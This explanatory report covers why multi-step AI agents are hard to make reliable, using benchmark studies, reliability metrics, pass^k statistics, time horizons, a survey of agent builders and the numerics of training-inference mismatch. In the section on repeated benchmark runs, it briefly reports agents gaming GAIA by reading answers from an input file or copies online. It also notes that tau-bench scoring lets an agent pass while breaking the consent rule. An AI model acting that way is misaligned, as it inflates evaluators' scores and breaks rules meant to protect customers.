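# Why agentic AI systems are hard to make reliable in production

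## What is an agentic AI system, and what would make it reliable?

An agentic AI system is software in which a language model uses tools to carry out a task over many steps, each depending on the result of the last. For example, a chatbot can explain a shop's refund rules, but an agentic system can look up the order, check it against those rules and issue the refund. The system's basic unit is the agent, a language model run in a loop in which it chooses an action, receives the result and chooses again. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a study for the Australian government, uses this loop to distinguish agents from software that only sends a prompt to a language model and uses the answer.

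Many organisations already have agents in production, meaning that real users use them on real data. Reid and colleagues consulted online marketplaces, insurers, financial firms and start-ups in mid-2026 and found two common patterns. Inside companies, agents write code or do research, and a person or a program checks the output. Customer-facing agents mostly have narrow jobs with strict limits, such as extracting information from submitted documents or answering queries from a handbook. Few firms had found a use for customer-facing agents without such strict limits.

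### One run of a refund agent

*τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) tests customer-service agents in a simulated online shop. In one of its tasks, slightly simplified here, a customer called Mei Davis wants to return a steel water bottle.

The run starts with a prompt, the text that the model receives. It contains the shop's policy, the customer's message and a set of tool schemas. A tool schema gives a tool's name, the arguments it takes and the format in which the agent must write them. The shop's return tool is called `return_delivered_order_items` and takes an order number, a list of item numbers and the payment method for the refund.

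The model produces its output from this prompt one token at a time, where a token is a word or part of a word. At each position, the model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, and the software running it picks one, usually with some randomness. This is one reason two runs of the same task can proceed differently.

The first output is a tool call, a line of text that names a look-up tool and gives the customer's name and postcode as arguments. The model cannot open a database itself, so it relies on the harness, the software around it that supplies prompts, tools, memory and stopping rules. The harness recognises the tool call, runs the matching function and adds the result, a customer number, to the text that the model receives next. Another call fetches the order, which has been delivered. The shop's policy requires the customer's consent before a return, so the next action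 is a message to the customer instead of a tool call. Once she agrees, the agent calls the return tool, which changes the order's status in the database to "return requested". The agent then confirms this to her. The run ends when the customer has nothing more to ask or when it reaches a stopping rule, such as the limit of thirty actions that Yao and colleagues set.

Any of these steps can go wrong. Yao and colleagues read 36 failed runs by GPT-4o, a 2024 OpenAI model. A little over half failed because the agent used a wrong argument in a tool call or gave the customer wrong information. In a quarter, the agent made the wrong decision under the shop's rules, and in the rest it finished only part of what the customer wanted.

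Many papers call the harness a "scaffold", but Reid and colleagues use "harness" for the part that runs the loop and "scaffold" for the part that supplies tools and memory. More importantly, *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a guide from Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, explains that testing an agent means testing the model and the harness together. The results may not hold if the same model runs in a different harness.

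A trace is the recorded sequence of messages, tool calls and results from a run. Anthropic distinguishes it from the outcome, which is the state of the world when the run ends. A trace can end with a message confirming a refund that does not exist in the database. Yao and colleagues therefore score a run by comparing the final database with the one correct version and checking that the customer received the information she needed. An agent can still pass if it breaks the shop's policy by issuing the return without asking the customer first, a limitation they acknowledge.

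A larger shop might split the job among several agents. A multi-agent system consists of two or more agents that exchange messages or share a workspace to do one job. Often it has an orchestrator, an agent or ordinary program that assigns work to other agents and checks or combines their results. Commercial coding agents already start worker agents this way to handle parts of a task in parallel. In customer service, Reid and colleagues mostly found a simpler design, in which a router passes the whole query to one specialist agent and takes no further part.

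### How developers make the model

Developers first pre-train a model to predict the next token across a very large body of text. That text now includes recorded agent runs, and *No Second Run* (2026) describes a stock of 134 billion tokens of them. Developers then post-train this base model by having it imitate examples or by reinforcement learning. In the imitation stage, the model learns from good runs. *WeAgent-MMGenEdit* (2026) uses a typical recipe, in which the model learns to predict the tokens the agent wrote, including tool calls, while the tools' results serve only as context. For the small model in *Nanbeige4.2-3B* (2026), developers raised the share of agent data during this stage from 5.7% to 68.9%. In the reinforcement learning stage that follows, the model attempts a task many times, a program or another model scores each attempt (a rollout), and training makes the choices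 in the better-scoring rollouts more likely. According to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), a short imitation phase sets the format of answers and tool calls, and reinforcement learning then builds the ability to use them. The model therefore leaves post-training with habits it formed on particular tools and formats.

Training and serving normally use different software. *Rethinking Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (Yu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual setup, in which an inference engine such as vLLM generates the rollouts and a separate training engine such as Megatron calculates how to adjust the model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour. An inference engine also later runs the model for users. Although both engines load the same weights, they give the same token slightly different probabilities, for numerical reasons. Some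 systems, such as *Avalon-M1* (2026), use one engine and one copy of the weights for both training and inference.

### Four dimensions of reliability

*Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (Pan, Hong and Xie, 2026) defines a system as reliable if it does its job dependably for a stated time under stated conditions, and there is evidence that it does. A new prompt, model or tool makes that evidence out of date for whatever it affects, which then needs to be tested again.

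In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) doubt that the classical formula for reliability, the probability of running without failure, can be applied to agents yet. The formula requires an agreed definition of failure, but it may be unclear whether an agent has failed if it reaches the right result by a forbidden route. It also requires a known range of demands, and nobody can list in advance every request or web page that an agent will meet. They are probably right about agents that use the open web, but the difficulty looks manageable for a refund agent, since the shop has a written policy, fifteen tools and a database that shows what happened.

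Their alternative is to measure reliability along four dimensions taken from aviation, nuclear power and other fields where failures can kill. Consistency means that the agent treats the same request the same way under the same conditions. Robustness means that its behaviour is stable under small changes. A customer who writes "send my money back" should fare no worse than one who asks for "a refund", and a new date format in the order database should make no difference. Predictability is how well the agent's stated confidence indicates where it will fail, so that the shop can pass doubtful cases to a person. Safety here means only that harm is bounded when something goes wrong. A refund to a stranger's card does more harm than a misfiled ticket, which takes a minute to fix. None of the four dimensions covers deliberate attacks on the agent.

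Twelve metrics put numbers on these dimensions. Each runs from 0 to 1, and higher is better.

| Dimension | Metric | Calculation |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Outcome | Average over tasks of (2p − 1)², where p is the success rate on repeated runs of one task |
| | Trajectory, by type of action | 1 minus the average difference between the mixes of actions in two runs of a task |
| | Trajectory, by order of action | 1 minus the average share of edits needed to turn one run's sequence of actions into another's |
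| | Resources | Falls from 1 towards 0 as cost, time and number of calls vary more between runs |
| Robustness | Fault | Success rate with simulated tool failures, divided by the normal success rate, capped at 1 |
| | Environment | The same ratio with renamed parameters, reordered fields or new data formats |
| | Prompt | The same ratio with reworded instructions |
| Predictability | Calibration | 1 minus the average gap between stated confidence and actual success rate |
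| | Discrimination | Share of success–failure pairs in which the success had the higher confidence |
| | Brier score | 1 minus the mean squared gap between confidence and result (1 for success, 0 for failure) |
| Safety | Compliance | Share of tasks in which the agent broke no rule |
| | Harm severity | 1 minus the average severity of the violations (low 0.25, medium 0.5, high 1) |

Rabanser and colleagues wanted these metrics to be independent of the agent's capability, so an agent can score well while failing most of its tasks. One that fails every time is perfectly consistent, and one that completes 30% of its tasks whether or not its tools fail gets the maximum score for fault robustness. The scores therefore mean little without the agent's success rate.

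Calibration can mislead as well. Suppose the refund agent reports 80% confidence on every request and handles 80% of them correctly. Its calibration is perfect, but the shop can't tell which fifth of the refunds to check. The agent's Brier score, which reflects both calibration and discrimination, is 0.84 on a scale where 1 is best. An agent that reported 100% confidence on its successes and 0% on its failures would score 1.

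The combined safety score is 1 minus the product of the share of tasks with a violation and the average severity of those violations. An agent that breaks a rule in one task out of a hundred, always with maximum severity, scores 0.99. Rabanser and colleagues leave safety out of their overall reliability score because averaging it with the other dimensions would hide rare disasters. Even on its own, a score of 0.99 looks better than it should to a shop that handles thousands of refunds a day. The score also depends on a language model to judge what counts as a violation, and that model makes mistakes.

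### What repeated runs reveal

The formula for outcome consistency comes from the variance of a yes-or-no result. If an agent succeeds on a task with probability p, the variance is p(1 − p), which peaks at 0.25 when p is 0.5. Dividing the variance by 0.25 and subtracting the result from 1 gives 1 − 4p(1 − p), which equals (2p − 1)². An agent that succeeds 80% of the time has a consistency of 0.6², or 0.36. Rabanser and colleagues imagine a refund agent that approves the same request three times out of five. If approval is correct, p is 0.6 and consistency is 0.04.

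Five runs per task, the number they used in their own tests, is a small sample that overstates the consistency of erratic agents. An agent with a 50% chance of success on each run has a true consistency of 0 but will score 0.2 on average over five runs.

Two other measures are calculated from the same p. The first, pass@k, is the probability that at least one of k attempts succeeds, or 1 − (1 − p)^k. Researchers adopted it for code generation, where automatic tests can identify the attempt that works. The second, pass^k ("pass hat k"), is the probability that all k attempts succeed, or p^k. Yao and colleagues introduced it for jobs like customer service. For the agent with an 80% success rate, pass@5 is 99.97% and pass^5 is 33%.

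Which of these figures matters depends on whether someone checks the agent's work. A programmer who asks an assistant for a fix, reads it and asks again if it is wrong will almost certainly have a good one within five tries. Pass@5 therefore describes assisted work fairly well, provided the programmer can recognise a bad answer and a failed attempt does no damage. An unattended refund agent meets neither condition, because no one reviews its decisions and it pays out money on its only attempt at each request. If five customers send in the same request, the chance that all five get the right treatment is 33%. For a 99% chance of handling a hundred such requests correctly, the agent would need a success rate of about 99.99% on each. Rabanser and colleagues conclude that an agent which succeeds on 90% of tasks and fails unpredictably on the rest may be a useful assistant but unacceptable working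 on its own.

Both formulas assume that attempts are independent and that p is constant, as Milletarì and Kundu (2026) state in *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability*. Live systems often violate these assumptions. If someone renames a field in the order database, every refund may fail until someone notices. At the same average success rate, failures that cluster like this leave more long stretches without an error than p^k predicts, separated by periods when many requests fail.

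A benchmark's pass^k can't be calculated by raising its average score to the power k. Two agents could both average 80% on ten tasks, one by succeeding 80% of the time on every task and the other by always succeeding on eight and always failing on two. The first agent has a consistency of 0.36 and a pass^5 of 33%, while the second has a consistency of 1 and a pass^5 of 80%. The second is far easier to use because the shop can send the two kinds of request it always fails to its staff. Milletarì and Kundu therefore compute pass^k for each task and then average the results. The two methods can give very different answers. GPT-4o averaged about 61% on the shop tasks in 2024, and the eighth power of that is 2%, but its measured pass^8 was close to 25%.

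The unbiased estimate of pass^k for a single task is the fraction of possible groups of k observed runs that contain only successes. If an agent succeeds in eight runs out of ten, 56 of the 252 possible groups of five contain only successes, so the estimate of pass^5 is 22%. Raising the observed success rate of 0.8 to the fifth power instead gives 33%. This method overestimates on average, because chance fluctuations in the observed rate raise its fifth power more than they lower it.

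### Three barriers

An agent can perform worse when the software and tools it runs with differ from those it was trained with, a problem called training-deployment mismatch. Agents that share a job can fail to coordinate, for example when one leaves out a detail that the next one needs. And when an agent refunds the wrong person, it may be unclear whether the model's developer, the deployer (the organisation that put the agent to use) or someone else has to explain the decision and bear its consequences. *Measuring Agents in Production* (2025) lists this question of responsibility among the challenges in its survey of people who build such systems.

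## How reliable are deployed agents, and what do their builders say holds them back?

*Measuring Agents in Production* points out that most production agents are proprietary and their owners publish little about them. Evidence on their reliability therefore comes mostly from benchmarks, where researchers can repeat a task and check the result, and from surveys of the people who build agents.

### Reliability has risen less than accuracy

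The most detailed benchmark results come from Rabanser and colleagues, who applied their twelve metrics to 15 models that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic released between early 2024 and mid-2026. They tested the models on two benchmarks. GAIA is a set of 165 questions that require web browsing, file handling and several steps of reasoning. In the airline part of τ-bench, an agent changes bookings and issues refunds for simulated customers. Another team had found errors, such as wrong answer keys, in 24 of the 50 airline tasks, so Rabanser and colleagues used the remaining 26.

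Each agent attempted every task five times. To test robustness, the researchers reworded each instruction five ways, injected tool faults with a probability of 20%, and changed data formats, for example from `flight_number` to `flightNumber` and from 14:00 to 2:00 PM. After each task, the agent rated its confidence from 0 to 100. The researchers also switched off deliberate randomness in token choice for models that allowed it, so any remaining inconsistency in those models came from other sources, such as rounding differences on busy servers.

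Over 24 months, accuracy climbed steadily while overall reliability, the average of the consistency, predictability and robustness scores, improved only slightly. Reliability gains were moderate on τ-bench and close to zero on GAIA. Reliability scores fall in a narrow range on the study's public dashboard, Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*. The least accurate agent succeeds on 16.7% of tasks and has a reliability score of 0.69, while the most accurate succeeds on 80.0% and scores 0.85.

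About four fifths of the difference between those two agents comes from predictability, which the overall score measures with the Brier score. The Brier score depends partly on accuracy. For example, an agent that always reports 100% confidence gets a Brier score equal to its success rate. Some of this small gain in reliability is therefore accuracy counted a second time.

Consistency hardly differs between the same two agents (0.72 and 0.77). The weak agent scores well because it fails the same tasks every time. The strong agent's outcome consistency is 0.85. Over five runs, a task scores 0.36 if one result differs from the rest and 0.04 if two do, so an average of 0.85 means that between 16% and 23% of tasks had mixed results. For the least consistent agent on the dashboard, which succeeds about half the time, the range is 47% to 70%. Agents tended to choose the same types of action on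 each run but in a different order. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones, perhaps because larger models have more ways to solve a problem.

These figures replace the lower range of 30% to 75% that Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan gave for outcome consistency in *New Paper*, an essay on the first draft of the study. The formula for that range mistakenly gave zero to any task without a unanimous result, so the range was in effect the share of tasks on which all five runs agreed. The Princeton team also found that agents could read GAIA's answers in an input file or look them up on websites that host copies, and blocked both routes for the final version.

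Most agents coped well with failing tools and renamed fields, but many did worse when the instruction was reworded, especially on GAIA. GAIA tasks use the open web, where a slightly different reading of the instruction can lead to a different search, while the tools in τ-bench leave few ways to act on a misreading. The high scores for altered formats may not hold for database migrations or new versions of a tool, which the tests did not include.

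Calibration clearly improved in recent models. Discrimination, the ability to give successes higher confidence than failures, improved on τ-bench but stalled or worsened on GAIA. The most accurate agent on the dashboard has a discrimination score of 0.54; random guessing would score 0.5. Recent models also broke fewer rules. Wrong charges and refunds remained the most common violation in the airline tasks, according to a language model that judged the traces.

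Rabanser and colleagues acknowledge that their two benchmarks cover a narrow range of real work and that another harness could produce different results, since they used only one for each benchmark. The newest models on the dashboard are GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Claude Opus 4.7, and it has no scores for later ones such as Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra. On GAIA, GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 were no more reliable than their predecessors.

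Other tests cover that newer generation, but they measure the quality of work, not repeatability. The research group Epoch AI gave models some of its own regular tasks, including graphic design and planning research projects. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) report in *We tried to automate Epoch* that the leaders, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, scored 65% on average against the group's marking criteria. A month later, Hong (2026) found in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none of six models, including the two in the title, met Epoch's standard for its employees.

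Rabanser and colleagues concede that agents may eventually become accurate enough that the pattern of their failures stops mattering. They argue that unsupervised agents in high-stakes work would need 99.9% to 99.999% accuracy to reach that point. The accuracy needed depends heavily on the job. They also concede that a straight line through their data reaches perfect reliability in three years, but they expect slower progress because they think each tenfold cut in unreliability will be about as hard as the one before. They more or less admit that this is a guess.

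### How small errors compound

Suppose a run has n steps, every step must succeed, and each succeeds with probability s regardless of what happened before. As with pass^k, the probabilities multiply, so the whole run succeeds with probability s^n. An agent that gets 99% of its steps right completes a ten-step run 90% of the time and a hundred-step run 37% of the time.

The formula also gives the longest run an agent can complete at a chosen success rate q, which is ln q / ln s steps. With s at 0.99, that is about 69 steps for a 50% success rate, 22 for 80% and one for 99%. The run length at 50% is about 3.1 times the length at 80% for any value of s, so the formula can be checked against data.

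Steps in real runs aren't independent, so s^n can be too high or too low. It is too low when agents detect and repair their own errors. Ritchie, Mehta and colleagues (2026) give an example in *The Hierarchy of Agentic Capabilities*, from a simulated computer-parts shop built by their employer, Surge AI, which sells such environments. A customer asked about graphics cards from "Vortex Labs", which the database listed as "VortexLabs". Three models searched with the space, found nothing and told the customer that the shop didn't stock the cards. Claude Sonnet 4.5 treated the empty result as suspicious and searched by product name instead. If an agent repairs nine errors in ten, a 1% error rate per step falls to an effective 0.1%, and success over a hundred steps rises from 37% to 90%.

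A small flaw can also make later steps harder. A vague note about which of two orders the customer meant may do no damage at step 5 but lead to the wrong refund at step 40. The per-step success rate s measured on short runs is then too high for long ones. But if researchers average over every step, including those after a run has gone wrong, one mistake that ruins ten later steps counts as eleven errors. That lowers s, so s^n is lower than the true chance of an error-free run.

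### Tests on short chains

*How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (Mittal, 2026) measured how success falls as the number of steps grows, using 10,664 runs by nine models. Three of the four task types fed the model a stream of operations, such as updates to account balances or edits to a string of text. In the fourth, the agent had to call a tool at each link of a hidden chain to find the next one, so it couldn't plan the route in advance. A program checked every answer exactly.

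Seven of the nine models always completed the hidden chain when it had two links. At sixteen links none succeeded more than a third of the time. The table gives success rates for five of the models. Its last column shows the square of the eight-link rate, which is the sixteen-link rate that s^n predicts if s stays the same.

| Model | 2 links | 4 links | 8 links | 16 links, measured | 16 links, predicted |
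|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Haiku | 1.00 | 0.47 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.20 | 0.07 | 0.04 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 1.00 | 0.93 | 0.67 | 0.00 | 0.45 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.67 | 0.27 | 0.45 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.87 | 0.13 | 0.76 |

The last three models did worse on long chains than compounding alone predicts. The samples look small, since every rate is a multiple of one fifteenth, but a fall from 0.87 to 0.13 is too large to be chance. A test that stopped at four links would have missed this drop. Across all four task types, a constant s fitted better than the alternatives in 28 of 36 combinations of model and task. In the other eight, success held up until a certain length and then fell sharply.

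Mittal also reports that accuracy per step fell from 0.58 in the first third of long runs to 0.44 in the last third, and concludes that the risk of error grows during a run. The drop doesn't establish this, because agents in this study rarely recovered from a mistake. Later steps therefore include more runs that had already gone wrong, and average accuracy would fall even if the risk of a first mistake stayed the same throughout. The chain results are better evidence that the risk grows.

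In another experiment, Mittal tested whether the number of steps or the amount of text caused the decline. When the model received a shorter history but performed the same operations, success fell faster as tasks grew longer. Putting every operation into a single prompt lowered success but left the rate of decline about the same. Operators often trim an agent's history to save money, and these results suggest that trimming can make agents less reliable on longer tasks, probably because it removes the agent's own earlier work. In 21% of runs, the harness couldn't parse at least one output as a valid action, and this became more common on longer tasks.

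From an average s of 0.61, Mittal projects success rates of 42% on eight-step tasks and 24% on hundred-step production tasks, the study's most quotable numbers. But 0.61 to the eighth power is 2%, and to the hundredth power practically zero. Averaging over models and tasks with very different values of s could produce such a slow decline, but Mittal describes a different calculation, so the projections are unreliable. The measured results are still valid, but they cover only artificial tasks and models that are small or now old.

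### Tests on long software tasks

Newer agents complete tasks far longer than sixteen tool calls. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, rates the difficulty of software tasks by how long they take a human expert. An agent's 50% time horizon is the task length at which it should succeed half the time, and its 80% horizon is the length at which it should succeed 80% of the time. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that these horizons describe difficulty for people. Agents usually finish the tasks several times faster.

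GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, had a 50% horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes. Its 80% horizon was 25 minutes, according to a forum post relaying METR's result (tdo, 2025, *tdko's Shortform*). If the number of steps grows in proportion to human time, s^n predicts a ratio of 3.1 between the two horizons, but the actual ratio is 5.5. The success rate therefore declines more gradually with task length than the formula predicts, and an operator who wants higher reliability has to give the agent much shorter tasks.

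METR's tests, which run each task six times, help explain this. On tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third and had mixed results on the rest. If it had an independent 50% chance of success on every run, only 3% of tasks would produce six identical results. Much of the outcome therefore depends on the particular task, such as whether it requires something the agent can't do.

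Task length is also an uneven guide to difficulty. Fithian's *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026) reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 models and found that 30-minute tasks are barely harder for AI than 2-minute tasks. Extending the time horizon from 3 to 30 minutes is therefore much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to 5 hours.

Horizons have grown quickly since GPT-5, and the estimates have become less certain. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives a 50% horizon of about 5 hours for Claude Opus 4.5 and about 12 hours for Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released two and a half months later. The 95% confidence interval for Opus 4.6 is wide, from 5.3 to 66 hours, because few of METR's tasks are long enough to challenge the model and many of the long ones have only estimated human times. METR has since warned that its task set gives unreliable results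 above 16 hours. In November 2026, METR's *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) still reported fast progress and growing difficulty in measuring it.

None of these results reaches the success rates an unattended agent needs. METR doesn't publish a 99% horizon because measuring one would require many more very short tasks, and a few faulty ones could distort the result. It expects horizons at higher success rates to grow about as fast as those at lower rates, so they would remain much shorter.

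METR's tasks are also tidier than most jobs. They are self-contained, a program can score them, and they require no knowledge of a company's history. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares horizons on METR's scale with figures that OpenAI and Google published about their own internal work. At 80% success, the METR-style horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's and 41 times as long as Google's. Naam estimated the METR-style horizons from a general index of AI capability rather than direct METR measurements, so the exact multiples are uncertain, but a gap would remain even if the estimates were off by a large factor.

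### How builders keep agents reliable enough to use

*Measuring Agents in Production* found that most builders keep agent runs short, which may reduce the risk of long unattended runs. The study draws on interviews with 20 teams and a survey of 306 practitioners, conducted between April and November 2025. Its main results come from the 86 survey responses about systems in production or in a pilot. Every survey question was optional, so the number of responses behind each headline percentage varies a lot.

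| Finding | Share | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| The agent runs at most ten steps before a person intervenes | 68% | 60 survey responses |
| People check the agent's output as part of evaluation | 74% | 31 survey responses |
| The team uses a model without training it further | 70% | 14 of 20 case studies |
| The agent follows a workflow set in advance | 80% | 16 of 20 case studies |
| The team has no benchmark of its own | 75% | 15 of 20 case studies |
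| Core technical performance is the biggest challenge | 38% | 29 survey responses |
| Transparency and governance is the biggest challenge | 3% | 29 survey responses |

If each step succeeds 99% of the time, a ten-step stretch succeeds about 90% of the time. If a person then fixes any mistakes, the next stretch starts from a correct state and errors no longer compound over the whole job. One healthcare team's agent must look up a patient's insurance cover, review medical necessity and identify risks in that order, but it decides how to complete each part.

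Teams also limit the damage an error can do. Six of the 20 gave their agents read-only access. One of these agents investigates faults in running software and writes a report for engineers, who make any changes. Another team lets its agent rewrite code in a copy of the real system and merges the result only after automatic tests. Just over half of the surveyed agents serve the company's own employees, who can spot mistakes before a customer does. These agents reached production because of such restrictions, so their success is weak evidence that the same models would be reliable without those limits.

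Seven of the teams interviewed lacked tests that covered what their agents do, and relied on experts while they built such tests. Five reported that their agents were correct less often on more complex tasks, particularly those that required combining different kinds of data. Another common problem was fitting an agent into old systems with existing security and compliance rules. Feedback can also be slow. An error by an AI agent that handles insurance may come to light only through a financial loss or a delay in a patient's treatment, whereas a coding team can run its tests within minutes.

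The sample leans towards success, largely because the main results leave out projects that never reached a pilot. Teams whose agents were too unreliable to launch might describe the obstacles differently. The researchers began with large technology companies in their own professional network, found further teams from there, and advertised the survey through Berkeley events, an online course and social media. The interviewed teams were mostly in the Americas. The researchers advise against treating their percentages as fixed estimates of how common a practice is.

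The data are also a year old, and models have improved a great deal since. The practice of setting strict limits seems to have lasted, since Reid and colleagues found it in their Australian consultations in mid-2026. Distrust also extends beyond builders, as Rabanser and colleagues cite a 2026 Anthropic study of more than 80,000 people in which the most common concern about AI was unreliability, including the work of checking answers. That study covered AI in general, so it doesn't measure how much companies trust agents.

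### Two awkward facts about the barriers

Builders give the three barriers unequal weight. In *Measuring Agents in Production*, 11 of 29 respondents put core technical performance first, and only one chose transparency and governance, which includes who is liable for an agent's decisions. Core technical performance covers speed, scale and computing costs as well as reliability. With only 29 answers, even if the respondents were a random sample, the true share of builders who put it first could plausibly be anywhere from about 23% to 56%.

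It is easy to read too much into the low rank of governance. The respondents build agents, and a company's lawyers or insurers might answer differently. Projects stopped by a legal department would not be among the deployed systems. Where an employee approves each action, it is also clear whom to ask when something goes wrong. Some legal worries probably fell under a separate category, compliance and user trust, which 17% ranked first. Still, the result is evidence against the claim that unclear responsibility is the main thing holding back agents already in use.

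Few teams train their own models, which complicates the first barrier. Of the 20 teams interviewed, five trained a model on examples at least some of the time, and one used a model trained by reinforcement learning. The others used models as their developers supplied them, partly to avoid retraining whenever a new version came out. Most deployers therefore have no training run of their own in which a mismatch could arise, and no easy way to train a mismatch out of a model they buy. They do control the harness, and 17 of the 20 teams wrote their own, with tools and formats that the model's developer may never have used in training.

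## Why can one model give different outputs in training software and serving software?

Training and serving software give the same token slightly different probabilities because computers round the numbers they store. Rounding makes the result of a long sum depend on the order of the additions, and the two kinds of software add in different orders. Researchers call the difference in probabilities the training-inference mismatch. It seems to do little harm to a finished model, but it can make reinforcement learning collapse.

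### Why the order of addition matters

Developers mostly train language models in BF16, a format that stores each number in 16 bits. *Defeating the Training-Inference Mismatch via FP16* (Qi, Liu et al., 2025) compares it with FP16, an older 16-bit format. BF16 uses 8 bits for range and 7 for precision, while FP16 uses 5 for range and 10 for precision. As a result, the next number after 1 that each format can represent is about 1.0078 in BF16 and about 1.001 in FP16.

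Suppose a computer adds 1, 0.003 and 0.003 in BF16, rounding after each step. If it starts with 1 + 0.003, the result rounds back to 1, and adding the second 0.003 gives 1 again. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 0.006, and 1 + 0.006 rounds up to 1.0078. In FP16, both orders give 1.0059. Rounding errors are eight times smaller in FP16, but the order can still change the result. For example, adding 0.0004 to 1 twice gives 1, while adding the two small numbers first gives 1.0010.

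The values inside a model are sums of thousands of products. A GPU computes each sum with a small program called a kernel, which splits the products into blocks, adds up the blocks in parallel and combines the subtotals. Inference engines use kernels designed for generating tokens one at a time as fast as possible. Training engines process a finished response all at once and must also calculate how to change the weights, so they use different kernels, which add in a different order.

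*Where Rounding Happens Matters* (Ke, Cai and Wang, 2026) shows that engines can also round in different places. Some software runs two operations separately and stores the intermediate result in BF16. Other software fuses them into one kernel, keeps the intermediate result in FP32, a more precise 32-bit format, and rounds to BF16 only at the end. The final BF16 results can therefore differ.

Even a single inference engine can give different outputs for the same input. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) reports that a GPU gives identical results, down to the last bit, when it repeats one matrix multiplication a thousand times. LMSYS's post about the SGLang inference engine, *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025), attributes the variation mostly to batch size. A server processes requests from many users in one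 batch, and its kernels split their sums differently for large and small batches. A customer who sends the same message twice can get two different answers because other people's requests changed the batch size.

Thinking Machines Lab wrote batch-invariant kernels, which split each sum the same way regardless of batch size. These kernels make an engine's outputs repeatable but usually slow it down. Two engines can still produce different outputs unless both use the same kernels and round in the same places. The number of GPUs that share a model also affects the output, and Zhang, Ding and colleagues designed kernels that add in a fixed tree-shaped order to remove that effect.

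Small differences have larger effects in a mixture-of-experts model. Each layer contains many small networks, called experts, and a router that sends each token to the few experts with the highest scores. If two experts have nearly equal scores, a rounding difference can change which one the router picks, and the token passes through different weights. Yu and colleagues loaded a 24-layer mixture-of-experts model into a training engine and an inference engine and compared them at 6,000 positions. The engines chose the same experts in every layer at only 8% of positions.

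Yu and colleagues also compared the probabilities that the engines gave to likely next tokens. These differed by a factor of more than 1.6 in 9.9% of cases, against 0.003% in a dense model, which has no experts to choose between. Different routing at the current token doesn't fully explain this, because differences of that size occurred in 4.5% of cases where the engines chose the same experts in every layer. Routing disagreements earlier in the text may account for some of these, but the researchers didn't force the engines to use the same experts, which would have tested this.

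### How small gaps add up

For each token in a rollout, the gap between the engines is

δ = log p_train − log p_rollout

Here p_rollout is the probability the inference engine assigned to the token when generating it, and p_train is the probability the training engine later calculates for the same token. If p_rollout is 0.51 and p_train is 0.50, δ is about −0.02.

Most gaps between the training and inference engines are small, but a few are large enough to change the text. In *Diagnosing Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning via a Zero-Mismatch Reference*, Zhong, Ling and colleagues (2026) examined a case in which an inference engine wrote "The problem states that there exist real numbers". The two engines nearly agreed on most of these words, but where the inference engine wrote "that", the training engine's first choice was a colon and a line break.

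The probability of a whole response is the product of its tokens' probabilities, so the gaps between the two engines' log probabilities add up over the response. In one 1.5-billion-parameter model, Ke and colleagues measured an average gap of −0.00065 per token over responses of about 5,600 tokens, or about −3.7 per response. The training engine therefore gave a typical response about a fortieth of the probability that the inference engine gave it. The average is negative because the inference engine more often picks tokens to which it gives a slightly higher probability than the training engine does.

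This matters for reinforcement learning because of what its formulas assume. A model's probabilities for its next token are called its policy. REINFORCE, the simplest method, draws responses y from the policy and changes the weights in the direction

average of A(y) × ∇ log π(y)

where π(y) is the training engine's probability for the response, ∇ log π(y) is the change in the weights that would raise it fastest, and A(y) is how far the response's score exceeds a baseline such as the average. The formula gives the right direction if the responses come from π. In practice they come from the inference engine's policy, μ, so the average update is slightly wrong.

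### Reweighting the rollouts

The standard correction is importance sampling, which multiplies each response's contribution by the weight

w(y) = π(y) / μ(y)

The logarithm of this weight is the sum of the gaps. Suppose a refund agent has two possible replies, A and B. The inference engine gives each a probability of 50%, while the training engine gives A 40% and B 60%. A hundred rollouts will contain about 50 of each. Weighting each A by 0.8 and each B by 1.2 makes them count as about 40 and 60, the mix that the training engine's policy would have produced.

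The correction is right on average, but it can be very noisy. If a response's gaps add up to 7, its weight w is about 1,100 and it dominates the batch. Truncated importance sampling replaces w with min(w, C), where C is a fixed cap. With C at 2, that response counts twice instead of about 1,100 times. The updates then vary much less from batch to batch, but they are biased because the responses with the highest weights count for too little. Lowering C reduces the variance further but increases the bias.

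Many systems calculate a separate weight for each token, which keeps the weights smaller. This adds another bias, since a token's weight doesn't account for the mismatch in the text before it. Systems can also discard responses whose weight exceeds the cap. In common implementations, calculating the weights requires an extra pass through the model, which Qi and colleagues estimate adds about 25% to the computation needed for training.

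Yu and colleagues argue that a single cap doesn't suit all tokens, because it acts mainly on those the model was unsure about. If the training engine's odds for a token are three times the inference engine's, the weight is 2 when the training engine's probability is 50%, but only 1.02 when it is 99%. They instead set the cap at 1 + 2.3(1 − p), where p is the training engine's probability, so that the cap tightens as confidence rises.

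In tests on three mixture-of-experts models, with three training runs each, this cap gave the highest average score on five maths benchmarks every time. The smallest improvement over no correction was on DeepSeek-V2-Lite, where the average rose from 35.8% to 37.2%. On Qwen1.5-MoE it rose from 31.0% to 34.8%, while a fixed cap of 2 reached 31.4%.

### Removing the mismatch and nothing else

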